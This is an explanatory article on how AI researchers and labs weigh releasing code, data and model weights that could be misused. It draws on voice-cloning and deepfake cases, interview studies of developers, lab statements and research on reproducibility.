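# How AI researchers and labs decide whether to release code and models that could be misused

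## What gets released, and why it can be misused

AI researchers and companies have to decide how much of their work to publish. A finished project usually produces code, training data, documentation, a trained model and a paper describing the method. Each of these is an artefact, a part of the project that the team can share separately. The team can release all, some or none of them, and can offer each one to anyone or only to people it has approved. The choice often depends on credit, cost and commercial advantage. It becomes a safety question when the work is dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends.

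Much of AI is dual-use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) compares it in this respect to human intelligence. A program that searches software for security holes helps both the people defending that software and the people attacking it, and a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Researchers therefore cannot avoid the problem just by picking harmless topics, though Brundage and colleagues thought some lines of work deserved special caution. Researchers can still choose what to release once the work is done.

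### What each artefact gives away

A paper describes a method and gives evidence that it works. Someone who wants the capability must still write the code, gather the data and pay for the training. Published code spares them the first of those jobs, but often only in part. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that many groups release source code without the settings that make it work well, or withhold one step of the data preparation. Published data lets other people retrain the system or check what went into it. Documentation and tutorials reduce the skill needed for all of this.

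The trained model, by contrast, is the finished capability. It consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI prepared with help from more than 100 experts. Someone who downloads such a model gets the result of that spending for free.

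Brundage and colleagues describe a range of openness, from a vague description, through an outline of the program, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The more a team releases, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result. This is true for hospitals and students as well as for people who would misuse it, so withholding material also slows legitimate work.

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes the danger of ready-to-run software, which people with little skill or only a passing wish to cause trouble can use, from the danger of models, data and code, which suit people with some technical ability. It also describes an "attention hazard", in which criminals get an idea from research that had not occurred to them. This can happen even when a paper is published without code or models, or when a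 newspaper interview discusses how dangerous the paper is. Keeping quiet also carries a risk, because phone companies and online platforms may build defences only after the public starts to worry.

### Open-weight is not the same as open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without its training data and training code. Companies often call such models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source AI Definition, from the group that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, the Open Source Initiative, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data may stay private if the developer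 cannot share it.

Meta's Llama models fall short of the usual standard because they come with a restrictive licence and without training code. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed two terms where the field had used one. "Completeness" is how many of a project's parts the developer publishes, out of the 17 they list, and "openness" is how freely the licences let people use those parts. They also cited a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had no licence.

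These distinctions matter much more to a scientist studying why a model behaves as it does than to someone who wants to misuse it, because misuse requires only the weights and the code to run them.

### From internal use to public download

Bengio and colleagues divide the range into seven levels. The example for the last level comes from White and colleagues.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
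|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access (a connection for other software) | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model without receiving the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
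| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Download all of it, under a licence that limits use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download all of it and use it freely | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Gated access means giving an artefact only to approved people or under conditions. It can apply at any of these levels, and to data as well as models. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a project on AI that keeps track of who is speaking, offers its cloned voices only for approved non-commercial research. Recipients must agree not to redistribute the audio, impersonate anyone or try to identify the original speakers.

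Not everyone can run a released model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting processors is easier, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. A closed model with a chat window, however, is open to people who could never install a model themselves. The hosted product may well have more potential misusers, but the company running it can monitor what they do.

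### Why a release cannot be undone

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on how fast users can send requests, and checks on accounts. These work because the developer's computers handle every request. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer can leave them all out. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

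Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can change the model's skills and behaviour, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. People fine-tune open-weight models to handle minority languages or draft medical notes. The same procedure, with different examples, undoes a model's refusals or makes it better at a harmful task. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the concern is mainly about the few who are determined to.

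Developers cannot take back weights once they have released them. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else saved or posted elsewhere. Developers also cannot fix flaws in copies that people have already downloaded. They can publish a better version, but users have to choose to switch, whereas the operator of a closed model can repair a flaw for all users at once.

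Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a team can publish the weights later but cannot take them back. This is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, though waiting also keeps the model from people who would use it well. Private weights can still be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

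### An example: cloning a voice

A voice-cloning system takes a short recording of a person and produces new speech in that person's voice. *MimicLM* (2026) describes a model that needs a three-second recording. Such systems can narrate audiobooks or speak for patients who are losing their speech, but criminals were already using synthetic voices for fraud in 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that a scammer will adopt the technique and keep using it only if the scammer knows about it, can put it to work, and finds it profitable. What a team publishes mostly affects whether the scammer can put it to work.

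A team may publish only a paper, as Microsoft roughly did in June 2024 with *VALL-E 2* (2024), which reported speech as good as a human's on two standard tests and came with recorded demonstrations. A machine-written entry in the OECD's international register of AI incidents, *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), records that the developers thought the model too dangerous for public release. To misuse the work starting from the paper, someone would need trained engineers, a large collection of recorded speech and the computers to train a model on it. Few fraudsters have these, but other researchers do, and some of them publish their work. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents a voice-cloning model trained on two existing speech collections, which its developers released while urging others to consider watermarks and consent checks.

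A team can instead offer voice cloning as a service and keep the weights. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system offered this way, in which every user must state that the speaker has consented. For the higher-quality clones, the speaker must also read a text live so that the system can compare the voices. The quick clones have no such check, as the developers acknowledge, so someone can misuse them by opening an account and falsely claiming consent. However, the false claim leaves a record, and the company can withdraw the service.

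A team can also publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part. In July 2025, Kyutai, a French laboratory, released the weights of a speech model without the component that turns a ten-second recording into a description of the voice, and offered a library of ready-made voices instead. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did something similar with MegaTTS 3 and invited researchers to submit short clips, which staff would check and then convert. Someone who wanted to misuse either model would have to rebuild the missing component, which is harder than downloading it but easier than building the whole system.

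Kyutai's restriction did not last. Its *Text-to-speech* page describes a newer model, released in January 2026, that runs on an ordinary processor and clones a voice from any audio sample. Misuse now required only a download and a recording of the victim. Ovadya and Whittlestone used the term "access ratchet" for this pattern, in which access to a technology grows and generally cannot shrink again.

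On 25 August 2025 Microsoft open-sourced *VibeVoice* (2025), a model that generates up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The project page continued to link to the weights, and a larger version stayed available on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* page. That page prohibits impersonating a person without recorded consent, but the rule depends on the good faith of whoever downloads the model.

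### The habit of openness, and the first challenge to it

AI researchers inherited their attachment to openness from open science, which holds that others should be able to inspect and repeat research, and from open-source software, where programmers build on each other's code. By 2018 the habit was so strong that, as Brundage and colleagues described, other people were reproducing new algorithms within days or weeks. Researchers in the field protested when a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, planned to charge for access.

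AI researchers were never quite as open in practice as in principle. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed that few researchers always published systems that others could simply run, and that many left out details needed for straightforward replication. Their reasons were more often practical or commercial than related to misuse.

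The first organised challenge came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, the laboratory OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, and let it influence what they study and whom they warn.
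- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, as security researchers do when they give a company time to repair a flaw before announcing it. They suggested studying risk assessments before publication, services that let people use a capability without receiving the code, and sharing among trusted organisations. They gave voice synthesis as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. They also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and some people at the workshop thought the concentration of power in a few organisations was the biggest threat.

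A year later OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and the argument became public and bad-tempered. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought much of the disagreement came from rarely stated beliefs about how bad the misuse would be, whether withholding a model would prevent it or only delay it, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming. Someone who thinks GPT-2 is harmless may still favour withholding it as practice if they expect later models to be worse.

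### Who takes part in the decision

Researchers usually make the first decision about releasing their work, and for an individual or a small open-source project, that may be the only decision. In a company, managers and reviewers also help decide. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it, weighing the benefits against the harm and considering how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk. Conferences can encourage release or caution. By 2019, many leading AI conferences were asking for code and data, while prestigious security conferences required responsible disclosure for submission.

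Later in the process, hosting platforms set the terms for what people may upload and can take a model down. Governments can act before or after a release. According to Bengio and colleagues, they face a dispute over whether open-weight models should meet extra requirements, such as more testing, or be exempt from some rules. Part of that dispute concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Brundage and colleagues urged caution about export controls, which states had tried to use on encryption software with poor results. AI resembles encryption in that it runs on general-purpose computers, has a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them.

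## The reasons developers give for releasing code and models

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which 96% of the deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. People who publish deepfake software almost certainly know this, so they are good people to ask why they publish. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven members of one open-source deepfake project. Large laboratories give some of the same reasons for releasing model weights.

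### Eleven members of one project

Widder and colleagues do not name the project. It grew out of a face-swapping program that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. The first leader copied the program to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License, a free-software licence. Its chat server and forum often had more than 500 people online at once. The researchers chose it as an extreme case because its leaders had publicly stated which uses they opposed.

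Widder asked the leaders for permission to recruit, wrote the invitation with them, and had one of them post it in the chat server. All eleven people who completed an interview identified as men. Most came from the United States or Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They had a median of seven years of programming experience and two years of AI experience. Some wrote or tested the code, while others helped users, moderated discussions or made deepfakes themselves, as a hobby or for a living.

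A sample like this can show which reasons people in a project give and how those reasons fit together, but not how common each reason is, even within the project. People who respond to a leader's invitation may well hold views closer to the leaders' than other members do. The study also included no women, whom pornographic deepfakes mostly depict, and nobody from a rival project whose GitHub page linked to a pornography site. Widder and colleagues warn that what people tell an interviewer is limited evidence of how they behave.

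### Freedom to use the code for any purpose

The free-software movement calls the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". The project's licence grants this right, and participants treated it as settling how the software could be used. One leader regretted that the project had little control over its users and said "we can't do anything about that".

That leader had helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, it was hard to change because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to consent. A moderator also thought that giving up open source would "kill the project", because volunteers would stop helping. These constraints are real but narrower than participants suggested. A licence sets out what users may do with code they already have, but does not oblige anyone to publish the next version, make it easier to install or leave out a filter.

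Freedom 0 therefore explains why the developers could not forbid particular uses, but it does not show that publishing does more good than harm. Someone might instead defend it by arguing that developers are poor judges of other people's purposes, so a rule without exceptions is safer than one each project can adjust. GitHub gives a practical version of this argument in its advice on licences, warning that businesses and experienced developers avoid projects that don't guarantee this freedom. The Ethical Source movement disagrees and wants developers to have a say in how their work is used. Participants did not seriously consider any alternative to an open-source licence.

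### Inevitability

Many participants thought deepfake technology would improve regardless of what they did. The original program had already spread, other projects were competing with theirs, and anyone who had downloaded the code could post it again. One participant said "this genie's out of the bottle". A leader discussing the software's likely use in an attempt to influence an election said the people responsible would otherwise have used another program.

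The argument that someone else will build the technology anyway is a claim about marginal risk, and it can be correct. If a rival program is equally good and equally easy to find, deleting one project protects almost nobody. But even when a capability is certain to arrive, its date, its cost and the skill needed to use it may not be settled. A year's delay gives platforms and legislators more time to prepare, and fewer people will use a program that takes days to set up than one that takes minutes. In a podcast interview with the Open Source Initiative, Widder accepted that the technology would probably improve without any particular volunteer, but thought it might do so more slowly because open-source projects are usually short of labour.

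The participants' remarks also suggest that the programs are not interchangeable. A professional deepfake creator said that a competing project could do what no other open-source program could. If programs differ that much, it matters which ones exist and who improves them.

Each developer may be right that leaving would change little, but the progress they call inevitable is made by people who reason this way. Widder and colleagues point out that stopping it would require agreement among volunteers, companies and governments that do not coordinate with one another. Inevitability is a fair reply to someone who expects one project to stop a technology by closing, but it is a poor reason to improve the software.

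### Neutral tools and removable restrictions

Several participants said that the project only supplied a tool and that users were responsible for what they did with it. They compared themselves to paint manufacturers and the makers of Photoshop. One of them conceded that deepfake software could do more harm than Photoshop but still left its use to "the individual conscience of the user".

The comparison is reasonable about blame, since the person who makes a pornographic fake of a neighbour is plainly more culpable than the programmer, but it leaves out how a tool's design affects the number of people who make such fakes. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Widder observed that a person can throw a gun like a frisbee or kill someone with a frisbee, but each object makes one of these uses much easier than the other.

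The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify the result as a deepfake. They decided against restrictions because anyone could delete them from open code. They also feared a "fork", a separate copy of the project that other people develop. Users who moved to an unrestricted fork would leave a community that had rules and moderators.

Removing a filter takes programming skill, however, and many of the people who want to make pornography do not have it. One participant made this point, saying restrictions "would stop a lot of people already". Widder calls such a restriction a speed bump, and argues that preventing even a tenth of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women affected. The worry about forks is harder to answer. A filter might do more harm than good if it drove most of the community to an unmoderated copy, and the interviews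 cannot establish how many users would move.

In the talk *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, Coraline Ada Ehmke draws four arguments from the study, including Freedom 0 (the freedom to run software for any purpose), the neutrality of tools, and inevitability, and asks whether they are "comforting fictions". All four deny responsibility, but some participants in the study also argued that publishing the software did good.

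### Wider access and public scepticism

One leader said machine learning mostly belonged to academics, and wanted to make it "as accessible as possible for people". Others were pleased that hobbyists could now produce work close to a visual-effects studio's. The project's public statement listed learning about AI, political commentary and art among the benefits.

Wider access is a better reason for release than inevitability because it is a benefit that people can weigh against the harm. But a developer who says that the project has opened deepfakes to ordinary people cannot also say that it has made no difference to who can create them. Making the program easier to use also helps harassers as well as satirists.

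Some participants thought the difficulty of making convincing fakes was a safeguard, because it took too much skill and hardware for most people with bad intentions. One suspected the leaders of keeping the software awkward to use on purpose. This reasoning assumes that people with the skill and expensive equipment wouldn't misuse the software. The leaders were also weakening the safeguard by working to make the results more realistic.

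The leaders also argued that exposure to deepfakes would "inoculate" the public by teaching people not to believe every video. This may help against political deception, but it does much less for the victims of pornographic deepfakes, because a woman can suffer humiliation or lose her job even if viewers know the video is fake. Scepticism may also make people doubt genuine recordings, and one participant feared that nobody would be able to trust video evidence any more. The public could instead learn about deepfakes from labelled examples, without everyone having the software.

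### Refusing help, and protecting a reputation

The project's leaders did try to discourage misuse. They published a statement of acceptable uses, banned people who asked for help with pornography, and refused them technical support. One leader summed up the approach as "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you". The ban also covered consensual pornography, partly because the leaders had no practical way to check consent.

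Refusing support works only while the software is hard to use, and only on people who are open about what they want. The same leader admitted that people misusing the software would not tell the project. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports the program sent back. He tried not to read those details and used the reports to fix bugs, because he wanted better software and did not think he could stop the use.

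Concern for reputation explains much of what the leaders did. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. A leader told Widder and colleagues that the public statements were a response to these actions. GitHub also required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page. Individuals worried about their own reputations too. Professionals wanted to distance themselves from pornography, and some had begun to call their work "synthetic media". One leader did not expect to feel particularly bad about misuse, but said it would bother him if a harmful video went viral with the project's name attached.

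Outsiders can see a project's forum and public statement much more easily than what users do at home. Pressure on the project's reputation therefore led its developers to set rules about discussion but leave the software unrestricted.

### Harms from how a system is built and from how it is used

Widder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, at opposite ends of a continuum. Implementation harms come from faults in code, data or algorithms that someone can fix without changing the system's purpose, such as a program predicting reoffending less accurately for one ethnic group. Use harms, such as those from pornographic deepfakes, come from what people use the system to do. Better code does not reduce these harms, and a more accurate face-swapping program makes the harm from deepfakes worse.

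Open source is good at dealing with implementation harms, because outsiders can read the code, find the fault and see who wrote it. One participant recalled a closed deepfake app whose developer had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on customers' computers, which outsiders could have spotted if they had been able to read the source code. Open source does little about use harms, because publishing the code doesn't reveal what users do with it.

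The argument that openness makes AI safer through outside scrutiny has force when the danger is a defect in the system. It has less force against misuse of a system that works well, because examining the system does not reveal who has bad intentions. The two dangers can overlap, since a design decision such as leaving out a filter changes which uses are easy.

### Professional developers and other deepfake communities

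Professional developers have options that the volunteers lacked. A company can turn down a customer's job, and one that runs its software on its own servers can filter what people upload, so neither can say, as the volunteers did, that the matter is out of its control. Maria Pawelec studied professional developers in an interview-based paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. According to the University of Tübingen's *Decent deepfakes?* (2024), she asked what the engineers and companies behind the technology believe in, how aware they are of its effects, and what part ethics plays in their daily work.

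The few professionals in Widder and colleagues' sample turned work down. One ran a marketing firm that followed journalism associations' standards, and another told prospective clients that the law might forbid the pornography they wanted. But professional and volunteer development overlap. Vice reported that Metaphysic, a commercial deepfake company, had used the volunteer-built DeepFaceLab in an advertisement for the Belgian Football Association. The company said it now used mostly its own software.

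Other communities appear less troubled than the eleven volunteers. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study of GitHub discussions in which people talked about non-consensual pornography in abstract technical terms and showed indifference to the harm. They also hid their identities, which suggests they knew others would disapprove. The contrast probably comes partly from method, since people explain themselves more carefully to an interviewer than to each other. The volunteers also worked on a project that already had an ethics policy, which must explain some of the difference.

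### What researchers think colleagues should share

Deepfake developers are a small and unusual group. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three parts of a research project, chosen at random from seven, using six possible answers from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

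Among respondents, 84% chose the strictest answer for a general description of the method, and 22% chose it for the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged to share code, data and models, but did not think sharing should be compulsory. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry on these questions.

In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of a piece of work before publishing it. Many people evidently support both openness and caution. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that both also appear in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, under which research should stay "open and accessible to all" but access should be limited where dangerous misuse is likely.

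These answers date from when OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, and few respondents were probably thinking of models that millions of people would download. Respondents also said what they thought the rule should be, but not why, so the 22% figure does not show whether the others were worried about misuse or just thought that a description of the method was enough.

### The reasons laboratories give

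According to Solaiman and colleagues, the usual motives for openness are scientific reproducibility, reliable products, data security and a more diverse economy. Laboratories that release weights seldom argue that their tools are neutral. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, gave a fairly full statement of its reasons in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), just after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their own models. It adds that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise the assumptions a model's developers built in, and that without strong open models the expertise to train and run AI could end up in a few laboratories.

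The company also writes that misuse is a real risk, that release is irreversible, and that releasing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe. It used something close to the inevitability argument when it asked whether Inkling would add materially to the risk from existing open models. But it treated this as a question to test before release, whereas the deepfake developers had assumed the answer.

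Of the reasons developers give, outside scrutiny needs the most qualification. Weights let people test a model as often as they like and study its internal workings, but they do not contain a readable record of the training data. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, warn that weights alone do not guarantee transparency or accountability while other important parts remain closed. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of R1 and described its training methods but did not disclose the training data.

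Safety research is a stronger reason to release model weights. Researchers who have the weights can attack a model in ways that a chat window does not allow, and so learn how easily its safeguards break. The same access lets other people remove those safeguards. A company could meet part of the need by giving the weights only to selected researchers, but it would then be choosing who scrutinizes its model.

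Plenty of evidence supports customisation as a reason for releasing models. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. The innovation arm of a Thai bank had built its Typhoon models on weights from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and Google, and a Polish non-profit had built Bielik from a Mistral model. Neither had to pay for the original training. A hosted fine-tuning service would be enough for some customers, but they would depend on the provider to keep offering it.

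Users care a good deal about local control of their data. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. One member needed a local model to protect the privacy of therapy patients. Another complained that a company had changed its hosted model without warning and broken the member's work. Members cited cost both for and against running models locally. One had processed eight billion tokens (pieces of text) for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest online provider would have charged $400. Another calculated that a new computer would need six years of constant use to pay for itself.

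Forum members also wanted models without the companies' safety filters, mostly for horror stories and erotic role-play. A laboratory that releases weights for customisation also makes this possible. Members did not worry much about misuse because they thought there would always be bad actors, whether or not models were available. This is the deepfake developers' inevitability argument, and it has the same gap.

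### Whether open weights spread power

Open weights spread the ability to use and adapt a model much more than the ability to decide what gets built. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer raises its prices, changes its policy or goes out of business. But the companies in Linåker and colleagues' sample made the main design decisions internally, and outsiders became involved after release. Downloads are also concentrated, with 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounting for 99% of them.

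Large companies can also benefit from open releases. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that volunteers' datasets, tests and fine-tuning techniques often enrich laboratories that keep their own models closed. Volunteers who believe they are building shared infrastructure may therefore be helping to concentrate power. This suggests that the claim that open weights spread power is better supported for the use of models than for control over them, though users would be even more dependent on large companies if every strong model were closed.

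### Commercial and national motives

Companies talk less about what they gain from releasing weights, although some have been frank. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the release of Llama by saying "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". A leaked Google memo recommended "letting open source work for us". Linåker and colleagues cite both, and their own interviews suggest that Meta gained wide use of its models. Its representative counted 650 million downloads of Llama and its derivatives, and about 60,000 modified versions uploaded by others. Meta's licence requires derived models to carry the Llama name, and developers with very many users need a special licence. The interviewee from EleutherAI, a non-profit, said it could work more flexibly because it was not trying to make anyone more dependent on it.

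Members of r/LocalLLaMA gave another commercial reason, which is that a company can give away one product to increase demand for a related one it sells. Some also suspected a political purpose, because rules on AI are harder to enforce once the weights are widely available. This was speculation, and Lee and colleagues offer no evidence from inside a company. Most members did not object to commercial motives as long as companies kept releasing models.

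A company's public reasons for releasing a model can be true even if it also has a commercial motive. Thai developers, for example, can build on Llama regardless of what Meta hopes to gain. But the motive affects how long a company will keep releasing weights, since one that does so to win users may stop once it has them.

Companies can also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. It later became secretive, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that everyone would come to see open-sourcing AI as unwise. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), other observers noted that the change coincided with models becoming economically useful. The timing fits both a safety motive and a commercial one, because a more capable model can do more damage and is worth more money. In August 2025, OpenAI released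 open weights again, with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

Governments give the clearest statements of national motives. Smith and colleagues note that the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of 2025 treats openness as a strategic priority. France funded work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning code library with more than 3.5 billion downloads, under its 2021 AI strategy. The government wanted to make French AI more competitive and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

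Public research institutes have similar aims. An interviewee from AI Singapore told Linåker and colleagues that partners often contributed more than they had promised because "they want to do something good for the region". The institute itself trained the first version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asia, but built later versions on weights from Meta and Google. This gave it strong models that no foreign company could switch off, but future versions would depend on what those companies chose to release.

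### Reasons for code and reasons for weights

A good reason for publishing code can be a weak reason for publishing weights, or the reverse, though discussions of openness often treat them as one thing.

| Reason | What code provides | What weights provide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Readers can find bugs, hidden functions and mistakes in the method | Testers can study how the model behaves, but cannot read off its training data |
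| Help from volunteers | Volunteers can repair the program itself | Volunteers mostly make their own adapted versions |
| Customisation | Users can change the method, but must then pay for training | Users can fine-tune the finished model |
| Local control of data | Users still need a trained model | Users can run the model privately, given suitable hardware and software |
| Spreading power | Others learn how to build such systems | Others can use a system they could not afford to build |

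The deepfake volunteers argued that open code attracts free help. That is sound for software, where a stranger can correct a faulty line and send the correction back, but nobody can correct a model's weights by reading them. According to research that Linåker and colleagues review, people in the community around a model on Hugging Face usually ask for documentation or support and seldom work on the model itself.

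Users of large language models tend to care more about weights. One member of r/LocalLLaMA called the source of such models "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford to retrain one. Others on the forum said openness requires data, training code and weights, so that people can rebuild the model. Another argued that a project is open source even if it publishes only the code that runs a model, since software licences have never required developers to supply every icon and image that a program uses.

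Academic researchers have tended to share code more often than weights. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) examined 146 papers on AI for programming, of which 65 shared code, 57 shared data and 15 shared weights. It suggests that earlier models were simple enough for others to retrain, and predicts that sharing weights will become more common as retraining gets more expensive. This explanation does not mention misuse. In research on models for satellite images and other geographical data, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 39% of papers did not release weights. About half of those, 19% of the total, did provide code, so anyone who wanted the model would have to try to retrain it.

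## Reproducibility as a reason for release

Scientists want others to be able to check a study's results, and many expect authors to publish whatever that requires. Reproducibility usually means that others can obtain the results again from what the authors share, but in arguments about release, people use the word for four different activities, which do not all require the same artefacts.

Suppose a hospital team reports a model that finds 95% of the tumours in a set of scans. A second team can rerun the experiment with the first team's code and scans to see whether it gets the same figure. It can repeat the experiment independently by writing its own program from the description in the paper. It can check the claim by running the finished model on new scans and counting the tumours the model misses, without knowing how it was trained. Or it can build on the work, perhaps by adapting the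 model to another organ.

Rerunning the original code is a fairly weak test of whether a finding is true, because a mistake in the code gives the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the work independently is a stronger test, but when it fails, the second team may not know whether the fault is in the original or in its own version. Building on the work hardly tests the finding, and it is the activity closest to misuse, since a person who adapts a model for fraud is also building on it.

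### How much sharing code and data helps

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, set out to reproduce 30 AI studies, the ten most-cited experimental papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to get. Of the remaining 22, seven had public code and data, and 15 had public data only.

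The team used the original code where it existed and otherwise wrote its own from the paper. It spent at most 40 working hours on each study and did not contact the original authors, because it believed the published material should be enough. An experiment counted as reproduced if it gave identical results, or different numbers that led to the same conclusion. A study was a partial success if only some of its experiments were reproduced.

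The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies with code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data only (33%). The gap is wider for full successes, with five of the seven and one of the 15.

Studies with poorly documented or incomplete code could still usually be reproduced, probably because even untidy code shows details that a paper leaves unclear. Twelve of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously. Two studies shared code that people could run but not read, and neither could be reproduced. (Gundersen and colleagues had counted these as sharing data only.) Poor documentation was more damaging for data than for code. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and all five attempts at reproduction failed.

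These percentages are rough, since one more failure among the seven would have cut 86% to 71%. The original authors also chose whether to share their code, and those who did may be more careful or have methods that are easier to repeat. The team often ran out of time at 40 hours. It did not complete every experiment in any of the studies with shared code, so even the full successes cover only the experiments it finished.

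Other attempts have had quite different results. Gundersen and colleagues cite three projects that ran other researchers' shared code and repeated only 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies they tried. They also cite Raff, who rewrote the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. Raff reproduced 63.5% of them, and 84% after contacting the authors. Gundersen and colleagues think 63.5% is probably too high for the field, because Raff worked on a narrow range of methods and got better at them. Still, the increase after contact suggests that authors who answer questions can make up for some of what they did not publish.

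Gundersen and colleagues did not examine weights separately, so their findings are not evidence for publishing weights. They also chose studies small enough to attempt on personal computers and a university-scale cluster. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a leading language model, even with all its code and data.

### The least an outsider needs

Many claims about a model can be checked with much less than a full release. The table gives the minimum for each.

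| Claim | Least an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a certain score on a public test | A hosted model that does not change, with enough requests to run the whole test |
| The company's service refuses dangerous requests | The same hosted service, with permission to attack it |
| The model stays safe after fine-tuning | The weights, or a hosted service that allows the same fine-tuning |
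| The program does what the paper describes | Readable source code, which a reviewer can inspect in confidence |
| The training method produces the reported result | Training code and settings, the data or a close substitute, any starting model, and enough computing power |
| The training data left out the test questions | The training data, or supervised access to it |
| An explanation of the model's internal workings is correct | The weights, or hosted tools that reveal its internal calculations |
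| Training cost a certain amount | Records of the computers used and their price |

Releasing only a model's weights does not make its training reproducible, because the weights are the output of training. Someone with only the weights cannot recover the training settings or find out how different data would have changed the model.

One example involves AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and his colleagues built OpenFold, a version that other researchers could train themselves. According to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, an article in the biotechnology news outlet GEN, they used it to test how well the program predicts types of shape missing from its training data. Proteins contain coils called alpha helices and flatter structures called beta sheets. A system trained only on helices could still predict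 the rough geometry of sheets. Nobody could have run that experiment on the finished AlphaFold 2 weights, because they were produced by training on both.

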